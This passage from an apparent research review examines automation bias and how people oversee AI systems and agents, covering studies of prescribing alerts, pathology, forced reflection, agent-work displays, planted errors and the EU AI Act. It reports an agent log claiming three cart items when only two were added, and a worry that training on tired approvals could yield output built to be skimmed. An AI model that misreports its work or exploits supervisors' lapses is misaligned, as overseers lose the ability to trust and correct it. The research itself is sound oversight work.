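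Workload, complexity and time pressure are different, though. A doctor may have 50 easy drafts to read (workload), one very hard draft (complexity), or ten seconds to read one easy draft (time pressure). The attention model applies most directly when other work competes with the draft for the doctor's attention. Its prediction is less clear when a doctor can give a hard draft her full attention.

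### Over-trust in a single task

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even when people had only one task, which challenges the view that it occurs only when they have several. They reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, in which people could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. The single tasks in which automation bias appeared typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation's answer was complicated to check.

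This may explain why people in the 1993 experiment did well when monitoring was their only task, since the automation's failures were probably much easier to see than a tumour on a mammogram.

Lyell and Coiera still conclude that automation bias seems to be associated with cognitive load, but in their account the load can come from the checking itself as well as from other tasks. An employer who takes away other tasks doesn't reduce the work of checking. A doctor with a single draft to check and a free afternoon may still accept a mistake if she would have to read ten years of records to find it.

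The review compares different studies, so it can't establish that complicated checking caused the bias. Diagnosis differs from monitoring in many ways, including how much people doubt their own judgement. Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies reported whether errors with automation were significantly more common than errors without it.

### An experiment on electronic prescribing

In an Australian experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) varied the complexity of the task separately from the quality of the aid. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference built into the software. They knew that the software's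 alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them.

For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For three others, it warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine but warned about a safe one, so the students could make both an omission error and a commission error. Simple cases had three medicines and complex cases had eight, with more symptoms, test results and other details to compare. In some simple cases, the software interrupted the students with a dose calculation.

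The table shows the percentage of students who made each error.

| Error and type of case | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, simple with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Withheld a safe medicine, simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
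| Withheld a safe medicine, simple with interruption | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Withheld a safe medicine, complex | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts prevented most errors. Compared with no alerts, wrong alerts raised the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine by 33.3 percentage points in simple cases and 26.7 points in complex ones. They also raised the share who withheld a safe medicine, by 65.8 points in simple cases and 51.7 points in complex ones.

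Lyell and colleagues found no significant effect of either complexity or interruptions on automation bias. Wrong alerts did slightly less damage in the complex cases, the opposite of what we would expect if complexity increased automation bias.

#### The strength of the test

The experiment is good evidence that automation bias doesn't require an especially complex task, but weaker evidence that overload makes no difference. Even without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine about as often in simple cases as in complex ones, so Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of case were too similar. The students rated the complex cases as more demanding, but that doesn't mean they were overloaded. They had no time limit and no other patients waiting, and after an interruption the screen showed them where they had stopped.

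The study also does not rule out a moderate effect. A rough calculation, which ignores that the same students did every case, gives the difference between 33.3 and 26.7 points a margin of error of about 16 points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from complexity reducing the effect of wrong alerts on missed errors by about 23 points to increasing it by about 10.

Other experiments on complexity had conflicting results. Lyell and colleagues describe a study by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) in which some people monitored gauges with marked danger zones, while others monitored raw numbers and had to remember the limits for four kinds of measurement. The people with raw numbers monitored less well. In a study by Goddard and others (2014), family doctors prescribed less accurately in difficult cases when they had no advice, but they were not more likely to follow wrong advice in those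 cases. Because difficulty clearly affected the doctors' accuracy, it is harder to explain this result by saying the cases were too similar in difficulty.

These results are compatible if complexity matters mainly when people have to keep watching something. Someone who has to remember four sets of limits may forget to check a display for a while, but a doctor deciding what to prescribe has the advice in front of her.

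### Lower load among students who missed errors

A second paper from the prescribing experiment compared the cognitive load of students who made errors with that of students who did not. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) summarise the results in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. Students who missed the dangerous medicine reported significantly lower load than those who caught it. Load did not differ between students who followed a false alarm and those who rejected it. If overload caused the errors, we would expect students who made them to report higher load, but neither comparison found this.

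Low effort may have caused the misses. A student who doesn't think hard about each medicine will find the task easy and overlook the danger. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera favour this explanation, which treats the students as cognitive misers.

Relying on the software could also have reduced the load. If a student trusts it to warn her, she doesn't need to compare every medicine with the patient's symptoms and allergies. Her reliance would then have caused both the low load and the miss. Both explanations could be true of the same student. She may begin by relying on the alerts, find the work easy, and see no reason to try harder.

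Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera report a similar but weaker pattern among students who made errors without any alerts. Reliance on alerts can't explain those errors, so low effort probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

Alternatively, catching the error may have increased the load. A student who discovers that two medicines interact has to decide which to leave out, while a student who notices nothing continues to the next patient. To test this, researchers would have to measure load before the student reaches the dangerous medicine, because a rating after the case can't separate the effort of searching from the effort of dealing with what the student found.

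In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when their workload falls, so someone with an easy job has less attention available if the machine fails. The prescribing results are compatible with this theory, but they don't show that capacity shrank, because a student with plenty of capacity could have chosen not to use it. If the theory is correct, making a supervisor's work as easy as possible could be a mistake.

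The low ratings don't completely rule out overload either, because a rating of cognitive load partly reflects how much effort a person chooses to make. Someone facing more information than they can process may give up, approve everything and report that the task was easy. But if that had been common in the prescribing experiment, misses should have risen in the complex cases, and they did not.

### Checking without noticing

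The prescribing software recorded which pages of the drug reference the students opened and for how long. When they opened it, they spent an average of 34% of their time on it if there was no alert, 18.2% if the alert was correct and 26.6% if it was wrong. They may have read more with wrong alerts than with correct ones because a warning about a safe medicine looked odd, or because they could not find the danger it described.

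Students who did not open the page for the dangerous medicine were usually more likely to miss the danger. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that the reduced checking caused the errors. That is plausible, although students who knew more about medicines may also have had a better idea of which pages to open.

Students often made the wrong decision even after opening the right page. Of those who opened it, 35% still missed the dangerous medicine when they had no alerts, and 46% missed it when the alerts were wrong. Of those who opened the page that contradicted a false alarm, 45.9% still withheld the safe medicine. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". An employer could therefore use a log of opened pages to check whether a doctor had looked at the evidence, but not whether she had understood it.

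Some students may have misread the page or failed to connect it with a detail about the patient, since even those without alerts often missed the danger. Relying on the software may also have made them read less carefully, which could explain the 11-point difference between wrong alerts and no alerts. But different kinds of students may have chosen to open the page in each condition, so this comparison is less reliable than the overall comparison of errors.

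#### Less reading per medicine

Complexity reduced checking. Students spent 33.6% of their time on the reference in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. We can estimate how long they spent on each medicine by combining these figures with the median time per case.

| | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 3 | 8 |
| Median time per case | 165 seconds | 325 seconds |
| Share of time on the reference | 33.6% | 19.5% |
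| Reference time per medicine | About 18 seconds | About 8 seconds |
| Other time per medicine | About 37 seconds | About 33 seconds |

The estimates are approximate because the shares cover only cases in which students opened the reference, while the median times cover all cases. Still, the students seem to have cut their reading per medicine by more than half while spending almost as long on everything else. Although they had no deadline, they cut back on checking when they had more to check, probably because they had to enter the prescriptions to finish.

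This supports the part of the overload hypothesis that says people check less when they have more work. The hypothesis also predicts that less checking leads people to accept more errors, but in this experiment students didn't accept more errors when the cases became more complex. They were about equally likely to open the page for the dangerous medicine in simple and complex cases, so they may have saved most of their time on pages that didn't matter. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call the result puzzling and suggest that even the simple cases may have been demanding enough to produce automation bias.

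### Time pressure in pathology

Time pressure is closer than extra information to what a supervisor with a long queue experiences. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied its effect on 28 people who work in pathology, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years of experience. For each of 20 tissue images, they estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images and no time limit for the rest.

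The AI was a working system whose detections were highly accurate for about half the images. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. They counted automation bias whenever an expert gave a correct estimate alone, then a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

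This happened in 38 of 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change the number, which was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown. But with so few cases, the true rates could plausibly differ by about four percentage points in either direction, which is more than half the 7% rate.

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone, so it is not the probability that an expert will accept a wrong suggestion. The rate would be higher among the cases in which automation bias was possible. However, an expert who judges the same image twice may change her mind without AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so we don't know how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

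Time pressure seemed to make the errors larger. In cases of automation bias, the experts' final estimates were wrong by an average of 19.4 percentage points without a countdown (19 cases) and 27.8 points with one (19 cases). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test this difference statistically. Individual errors varied so much (standard deviations of 17.4 and 20.7 points) that chance could easily explain the difference.

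#### Anchoring on the AI's estimate

Time pressure also had a small effect on anchoring, the tendency for a piece of information that people have seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the AI as

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the expert's estimate without AI. If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 20%, and her final answer is 30%, the score is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that she ignored the AI, and a score of 1 means that she adopted its figure.

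The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. If an expert and the AI were 20 points apart, the countdown would move the expert's answer about one point further toward the AI's. In a second analysis, the estimated weight that experts gave to the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight they gave to their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

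The reliance score can rise even if the AI has no influence. If the expert's second answer had been 50%, she would have moved away from the AI's 20%, but her score would still have been 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. People in a hurry probably give less consistent answers, which alone could raise their scores. The second analysis accounts for direction but has a related weakness. If first estimates are less consistent under time pressure, they predict the final answer less well, and an AI estimate that is often right will appear to gain influence.

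Greater reliance under time pressure may also be reasonable. Without AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they had to hurry, while the AI's estimates did not get worse. With AI, the average error was lower, at 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. People whose judgement has become less reliable should give more weight to a source that is as reliable as before. To show that time pressure causes over-trust, researchers would have to show that people rely on AI more than their loss of accuracy justifies.

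Earlier findings on time pressure also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. In a third, people using AI to predict students' performance found it harder to move away from its suggestion when they had less time. A pathologist with a queue of 80 slides can also spend longer on a difficult one and make up the time later, which the countdown in this experiment did not allow.

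### When overload reduces reliance

Overload can make people ignore advice, because understanding it takes effort. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people followed algorithmic advice less when it took more effort to process, and argues that experts face an additional burden because they repeatedly have to decide whether to trust the AI over their own judgement. A specialist with a full waiting room may therefore close the AI's report without reading it.

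Task complexity can also raise or lower reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, finds that people without expertise tend to depend more on AI advice as tasks become more complex. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated text as their assignments demanded more advanced thinking. The participants may have found the AI less useful for those assignments, and using less of its text doesn't show that they were better at spotting its mistakes.

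These findings make more sense if we ask which part of the work has become harder. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an account by Vasconcelos and others in which people weigh the effort of engaging with an AI's output against what they gain from it. The table applies this reasoning to a doctor who has little time or attention to spare.

| What becomes harder | Likely response |
|---|---|
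| Answering without AI | Uses the AI's answer more often |
| Checking the AI's answer | Accepts or rejects it without checking |
| Understanding the AI's answer | Ignores it |

In practice, more than one part of a task may become harder at once. For example, a complicated patient makes the doctor's own reply harder to write and the AI's draft harder to check, so a study that varies only "complexity" can easily produce mixed results.

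Overload may also affect omission and commission errors differently. A doctor can save effort by ignoring an alert, but catching a problem the software didn't flag takes extra effort because she has to look for it herself. An overloaded doctor might therefore follow fewer false alarms but miss more unflagged problems. In the prescribing experiment, interrupted students followed fewer false alarms (59.5%, compared with 69.2% in uninterrupted simple cases), but the difference was not statistically significant, and they did not miss more of the dangerous medicines than the other students.

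### Stress and reliance on AI

In several recent studies, students answered questions about both stress and dependence on AI. *Academic involution atmosphere and AI dependence among university students* explains why the two might be related. Students under pressure look for ways to cope, and an AI tool gives them immediate answers and help with writing. This can be useful, but a student who repeatedly copes this way may come to feel less capable without the tool.

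Dependence may also cause distress. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* argues that students who give their work to AI may have fewer chances to master that work themselves, which could leave them less confident and more vulnerable to stress. Dependence and distress could reinforce each other.

The questionnaires are also imperfect measures of over-trust. *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* measures AI dependence with five statements, including "I feel unprotected when I do not have access to AI". It also measures academic stress, and a generally anxious student is likely to score high on both. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* includes a statement closer to automation bias, about often requesting answers from AI "without thinking for myself first". However, students can think first and still accept a wrong answer, or request an answer first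 and then check it carefully.

Studies of over-reliance itself also have odd results. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes six studies on relying on AI for thinking. In one, students' negative emotions about their studies were linked to over-reliance indirectly, through the expectation that AI would improve their performance. In another, students who reported more critical thinking also reported more over-reliance. They may have overestimated their critical thinking, or the questionnaire may have measured frequent use instead of uncritical use.

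These students also differed from supervisors in that their stress came mainly from their studies, apart from anxiety about AI, which resembles technostress. The questionnaires did not test whether the students could catch the AI's errors. We therefore can't infer from these results that technostress makes a doctor or programmer approve more wrong outputs.

#### Deference and avoidance

Stress could plausibly make supervisors defer to AI more. Rosbach and colleagues cite research by Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), who found that anxiety motivates people to seek and use advice. A doctor who feels she doesn't understand the AI well enough to question it may accept its draft for the same reason. If she has too many drafts to check, accepting them also removes the immediate source of stress.

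Stress could equally make her avoid the AI. She may delete every draft because she resents learning another system or fears that it will replace her. She would then avoid the AI's mistakes but lose its help. Or she may use the AI and check everything twice because she expects to take the blame if a patient is harmed. These reactions match different sources of technostress, so a total score may combine people who respond in opposite ways.

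Suppose doctors normally accept half of the wrong drafts they see. Under stress, half of the doctors become more deferential and accept 70%, while the other half become more suspicious and accept 30%. The average is still 50%, so a survey would find no correlation between stress and over-trust, even though stress had changed every doctor's behaviour. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same doctors through calm and stressful periods and test them with drafts that contain known errors.

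People who over-trust AI might even be less stressed, just as those who missed the dangerous medicine in the prescribing experiment had lower load. If so, an employer who looked for failing supervisors only among the most stressed would overlook many who had stopped checking.

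## Which remedies reduce over-trust without adding to the load?

Most remedies for over-trust require supervisors to think harder or look at more evidence, while most remedies for overload give them less to check. A doctor who has to write her own answer before she sees an AI draft may catch more errors, but she loses the time the draft was supposed to save. If the clinic sends simple drafts without her review, she has less to do but can't catch the errors in them.

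A remedy can reduce over-trust without adding to the load if it makes each check easier or directs the supervisor's effort to the outputs most likely to be wrong.

### Forced reflection

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think about a question before they can act on the AI's answer. Doctors used them before AI, for example as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in three of every 12 meals.

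Three designs made people reflect before relying on the AI's suggestion. One showed the suggestion only on request, another made people answer first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. Two comparison groups either saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately or had no AI. When the AI was wrong, people followed it in 64% of cases if they saw the suggestion immediately and in 48% if they were made to reflect. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove, with the middle row estimated from the other two.

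| Meals | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong about a meal, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy, apparently because accuracy fell by about five percentage points when the AI was right. In those cases, people may have stuck to their first answers or never asked for the AI's suggestion.

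That loss could be due to chance. If it is real, forced reflection raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, it would prevent about two mistakes in 1,000 cases and cause about 50. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting an AI error did about 26 times as much harm as a mistake caused by forced reflection. A clinic might therefore reserve forced reflection for riskier drafts, such as those about new symptoms.

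People rated the task about equally difficult with forced reflection and with immediate suggestions (2.84 and 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5), although they found the system more complex with forced reflection. These ratings don't measure time, and a 30-second wait per message would add 20 minutes to the day of a doctor with 40 messages. A remedy that feels effortless may also not be working, because people who found the task harder did better when the AI was wrong. Similarly, in the prescribing experiment, students who caught the dangerous medicine reported higher load.

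Forced reflection may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking and those who enjoy it less improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient to replace. Only the first group improved significantly on a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement.

#### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forced reflection to the plans that AI systems present before or alongside their work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a step. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third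 group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Scores based on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between the groups. The questions may have added little to the work because participants already had long documents and drafts to read.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. However, the people who answered it significantly outperformed only those who answered the "what if" question, not the control group. In a regression, their odds of giving accurate feedback were even lower than the control group's (odds ratio 0.45). The regression may have counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones, because it also shows higher accuracy on tasks with errors, while the raw results show lower accuracy. If so, the question about assumptions did help. Until someone resolves this, the study is better evidence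 that such questions add little perceived workload than that they reduce over-trust.

Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, even though the group that answered it had the highest rate of over-reliance. Employers therefore can't choose a remedy just by asking people which one they like.

### Explanations

An explanation can make checking easier by showing where the AI went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

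| Output | Average length | Model's accuracy | Doctors' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 209 words | 65% (top of list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was correct.

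Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so doctors who saw that reasoning had better advice to follow. In cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, the researchers found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning. A regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured it, so the format may have helped somewhat.

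The ranked list did badly, which is surprising because doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps the order made the first diagnosis look more certain than it was. The model also made mistakes on different cases in each format, and the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more plausible than those in the other formats.

Step-by-step reasoning added about 126 words to a short answer, or roughly half a minute of reading per case. The extra time may be reasonable for a difficult scan, but reading the reasoning does not replace looking at the image.

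#### Displays of an agent's work

Agents leave long records of their work, which supervisors find tiring to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company run several tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and in 10 of 12 attempts the person and the agent together got it wrong. In another task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

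The researchers then tested three ways of summarising an agent's work, with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors when given a flowchart of the process and the most when given a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent with a good plan can still carry out a step incorrectly.

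In a final study, 12 people tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are imprecise because the study was small, but they suggest that a clearer display can reduce effort without improving detection, and a confident supervisor is less likely to check the agent's work again.

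*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) presents an interface based on the idea that programmers need relevant information at the right time rather than just more information. When a programmer is about to evaluate an agent's change, the interface shows how that change affects the program's structure. This could shorten the search for evidence, which is often the slowest part of checking, but a display helps only if it includes the part where something went wrong.

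### Warnings and training

A warning takes almost no effort to give, but it reduces over-trust only if people respond by checking more. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some were told that the system could make errors, some were reminded that they were responsible for the decision, and others received only general information. Those told about errors checked the system's recommendations more intensively, but those reminded of their responsibility did not.

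The second result fits the earlier experiments with pilots, in which making people accountable had no significant effect. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who checked more also selected more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may be more likely to do both.

Warnings have failed to prevent over-trust elsewhere. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that alerts could be wrong and still followed them, and a language model misled doctors even after they were trained in AI literacy. People can't learn where to look from a general warning. In their inventory of remedies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching supervisors what kinds of errors to expect and how to weigh an AI's claims against outside evidence. A doctor who knows that drafts often skip follow-up questions could look for those first, which takes less effort than being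 equally suspicious of every sentence. She would still need to check for other errors sometimes, or the training would lead her to miss them.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people to notice when their attention is fading. This may be difficult, since some pilots in the earlier experiments remembered seeing evidence that was not there.

### Planted errors

An employer can add known errors to an AI's output and see whether supervisors catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic planted commands that only 13.6% of testers refused, which shows that the method can measure careless approval. The experiment did not test whether the method also reduces carelessness.

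Planting errors could help for two reasons. It makes mistakes less rare, which gives the supervisor more reason to keep looking, and it lets her employer tell her immediately when she has missed a planted one. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 drafts were bad and only 14% of the reviewer's objections were justified. Adding 40 bad drafts would raise that share to about 45% and give her only 4% more drafts to read.

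Judging one person fairly takes many planted errors. If she catches 8 out of 10, her long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she catches 32 out of 40, the range narrows to 64% to 91%.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are cruder, the reviewer may learn to spot them and still miss the AI's subtler mistakes. The software must remove any planted error the reviewer approves before it reaches a patient or deletes a file.

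Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to evaluate performance. Supervisors may then focus on passing the test. A doctor who fears failing might reject more good drafts, which would protect her score but waste her time.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, so sending supervisors fewer could reduce both over-trust and load. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and its supervisor has 100 minutes to review them. At six seconds each, she might catch 20% of the dangerous ones. If software instead selects 100 requests for her and approves the rest, she has a minute for each and might catch 80% of the dangerous ones she sees. She would then stop more dangerous actions in the same time, as long as the software selects more than a quarter of the dangerous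 requests (20% ÷ 80%).

These figures are invented, but they show that the sorting can help without being perfect. It must be better than chance, though, since a random selection of 100 requests would contain only about a tenth of the dangerous ones. The supervisor never sees the requests that the software approves by mistake, so someone should review a sample of all approved requests to find out how many are dangerous.

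Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the number of approvals. An employer can let the agent act freely within set limits, or have software check properties that require no human judgement. In batch review, the agent completes a unit of work before the supervisor examines all the changes at once. This avoids many interruptions and makes it easier to see how the changes fit together. Batch review is suitable only for actions that the supervisor can undo, because the agent has already taken them by the time she reviews them.

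Checking everything can also be frustrating. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes, reviewing borderline cases, or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

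Looking for typical mistakes could catch more errors for the same effort, but choosing to check the most enjoyable answers probably wouldn't, because the AI's errors may be in other answers. Faas and colleagues used workshops to develop twelve design considerations for oversight software, meant to keep people motivated as well as effective. The workshops did not test whether software designed this way helps people catch more errors.

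### Limits, rotation and practice

Limiting the number of agents per person is perhaps the most direct remedy for overload, but the inventory by Mitchell and colleagues does not include it. In the queue described earlier, cutting a programmer's requests from 16 to 10 an hour would leave half her time free. But she may not use that time to check more carefully. The students in the prescribing experiment accepted wrong alerts even though they had no deadline.

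To set a good limit on how many agents one person supervises, an employer could give the same people different numbers of agents, plant errors, and find the number at which they start to miss more of them. This would measure supervision directly instead of relying on how busy people feel.

Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. In vigilance experiments, people typically began to miss more signals after 20 to 30 minutes. A five-minute break after every half hour would take up about a seventh of a supervisor's time, though a tired supervisor might lose some of that time anyway without breaks.

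Another drawback of rotation is that the next supervisor has to learn what the agents have been doing. This adds little work for a doctor who reviews separate messages, but much more for a programmer who takes over a half-finished project, because she has to read the earlier instructions and changes before she can judge the next change.

Regular practice without AI is meant to prevent the loss of skill that comes from leaving the work to a machine. It can add little time for people who already check the AI's work properly. In the earlier example, a doctor needed 210 seconds to answer a message alone and 190 seconds to check an AI draft properly. If she wrote one reply in ten without AI, her average would rise from 190 to 192 seconds, or about 1%. If she normally skipped the checks and took only 70 seconds, the same practice would raise her average to 84 seconds, or 20%.

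Employers can also change what they reward. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and having outputs approved by people who don't benefit from the approval. The software company that told engineers to double their merged pull requests gave them an incentive to scrutinize less. Employer support is associated with less strain from technology and may make oversight easier to tolerate, but it won't help much if careful reviewers miss their targets.

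### Tested remedies and proposals

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six categories. They argue for the remedies but do not test them, although some draw on earlier experiments with other kinds of automation. The table compares these remedies with the tests on AI agents and AI-written plans described so far.

| Category | Examples | Evidence from supervising agents or plans |
|---|---|---|
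| Strategic friction | Deciding first, answering questions before approval | Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about prepared plans, with conflicting results |
| Decision design | Batch review, automated checks, clearer displays | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found faster checking but no clear gain in accuracy |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, records of review times | Anthropic used planted commands to measure reviewers, not to improve them |
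| Training and exercises | Practice without AI, training in likely errors | Proposal |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Proposal |
| Role design | Suitable expertise, separate roles, better incentives | Proposal |

Long and colleagues' tool for developers who run several agents is also an example of decision design. It raised the developers' output but not their sense of control.

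Two of the monitoring ideas are new. One is to record whether a supervisor asks for more information when the stakes rise, since someone who has stopped asking may have stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires. Mitchell and colleagues worry that it might, because companies often use human feedback to train AI. If tired people approve smooth summaries and the company counts those approvals as successes, training may produce more smooth summaries and so reduce scrutiny further.

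This risk is plausible but has not been observed. Companies could reduce it by excluding approvals from people who miss planted errors, or by independently checking a sample of approved work before using it for training.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some of those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers must also enable these overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. These duties now start in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

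Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find it odd that the Act names no others, such as confirmation bias or algorithm aversion, which can also distort a supervisor's judgement. The Act's legislative history does not explain why only automation bias is named. Focusing on it alone could even backfire if supervisors concluded that rejecting more AI outputs always meant better oversight.

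Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. Providers must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A hospital, for example, decides how many drafts a doctor has to review and whether she has time to open the chart. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, but only providers have a specific duty concerning automation bias.

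According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act requires overseers to be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output, and intervene or override it. None of these requirements limits how much one person has to check. A regulator might still argue that a person with hundreds of requests an hour can't meet the general requirement of effective oversight. That argument would be easier to make with a measured limit for the task in question.

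#### Proving automation bias

The experiments suggest that awareness is a weak goal. Pilots who knew that a single message was not enough to diagnose a fire still shut down an engine. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, which supervisors could read and understand without changing how they work.

It is also hard to prove that automation bias has occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions, nobody can establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. For example, two careful officials may disagree about an asylum claim even if neither has seen an AI's recommendation.

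Planted errors could help because their correct answers are known. But missing one doesn't by itself prove automation bias, since the supervisor might have made the same mistake without AI, as the Spanish family doctors often did. A regulator would have to compare people who saw the AI's output with similar people who did not. This could show that a system increases errors across a group, but not that automation bias caused a particular decision.

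Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable. The standards could require evidence that supervisors catch errors under normal working conditions. This would make workload part of the assessment without setting a single fixed limit for every job.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

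In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several mistaken assumptions. It does not offer the document as a legal interpretation.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems will operate in the conditions their designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
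| Systems will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed an algorithm's predictions about reoffending |
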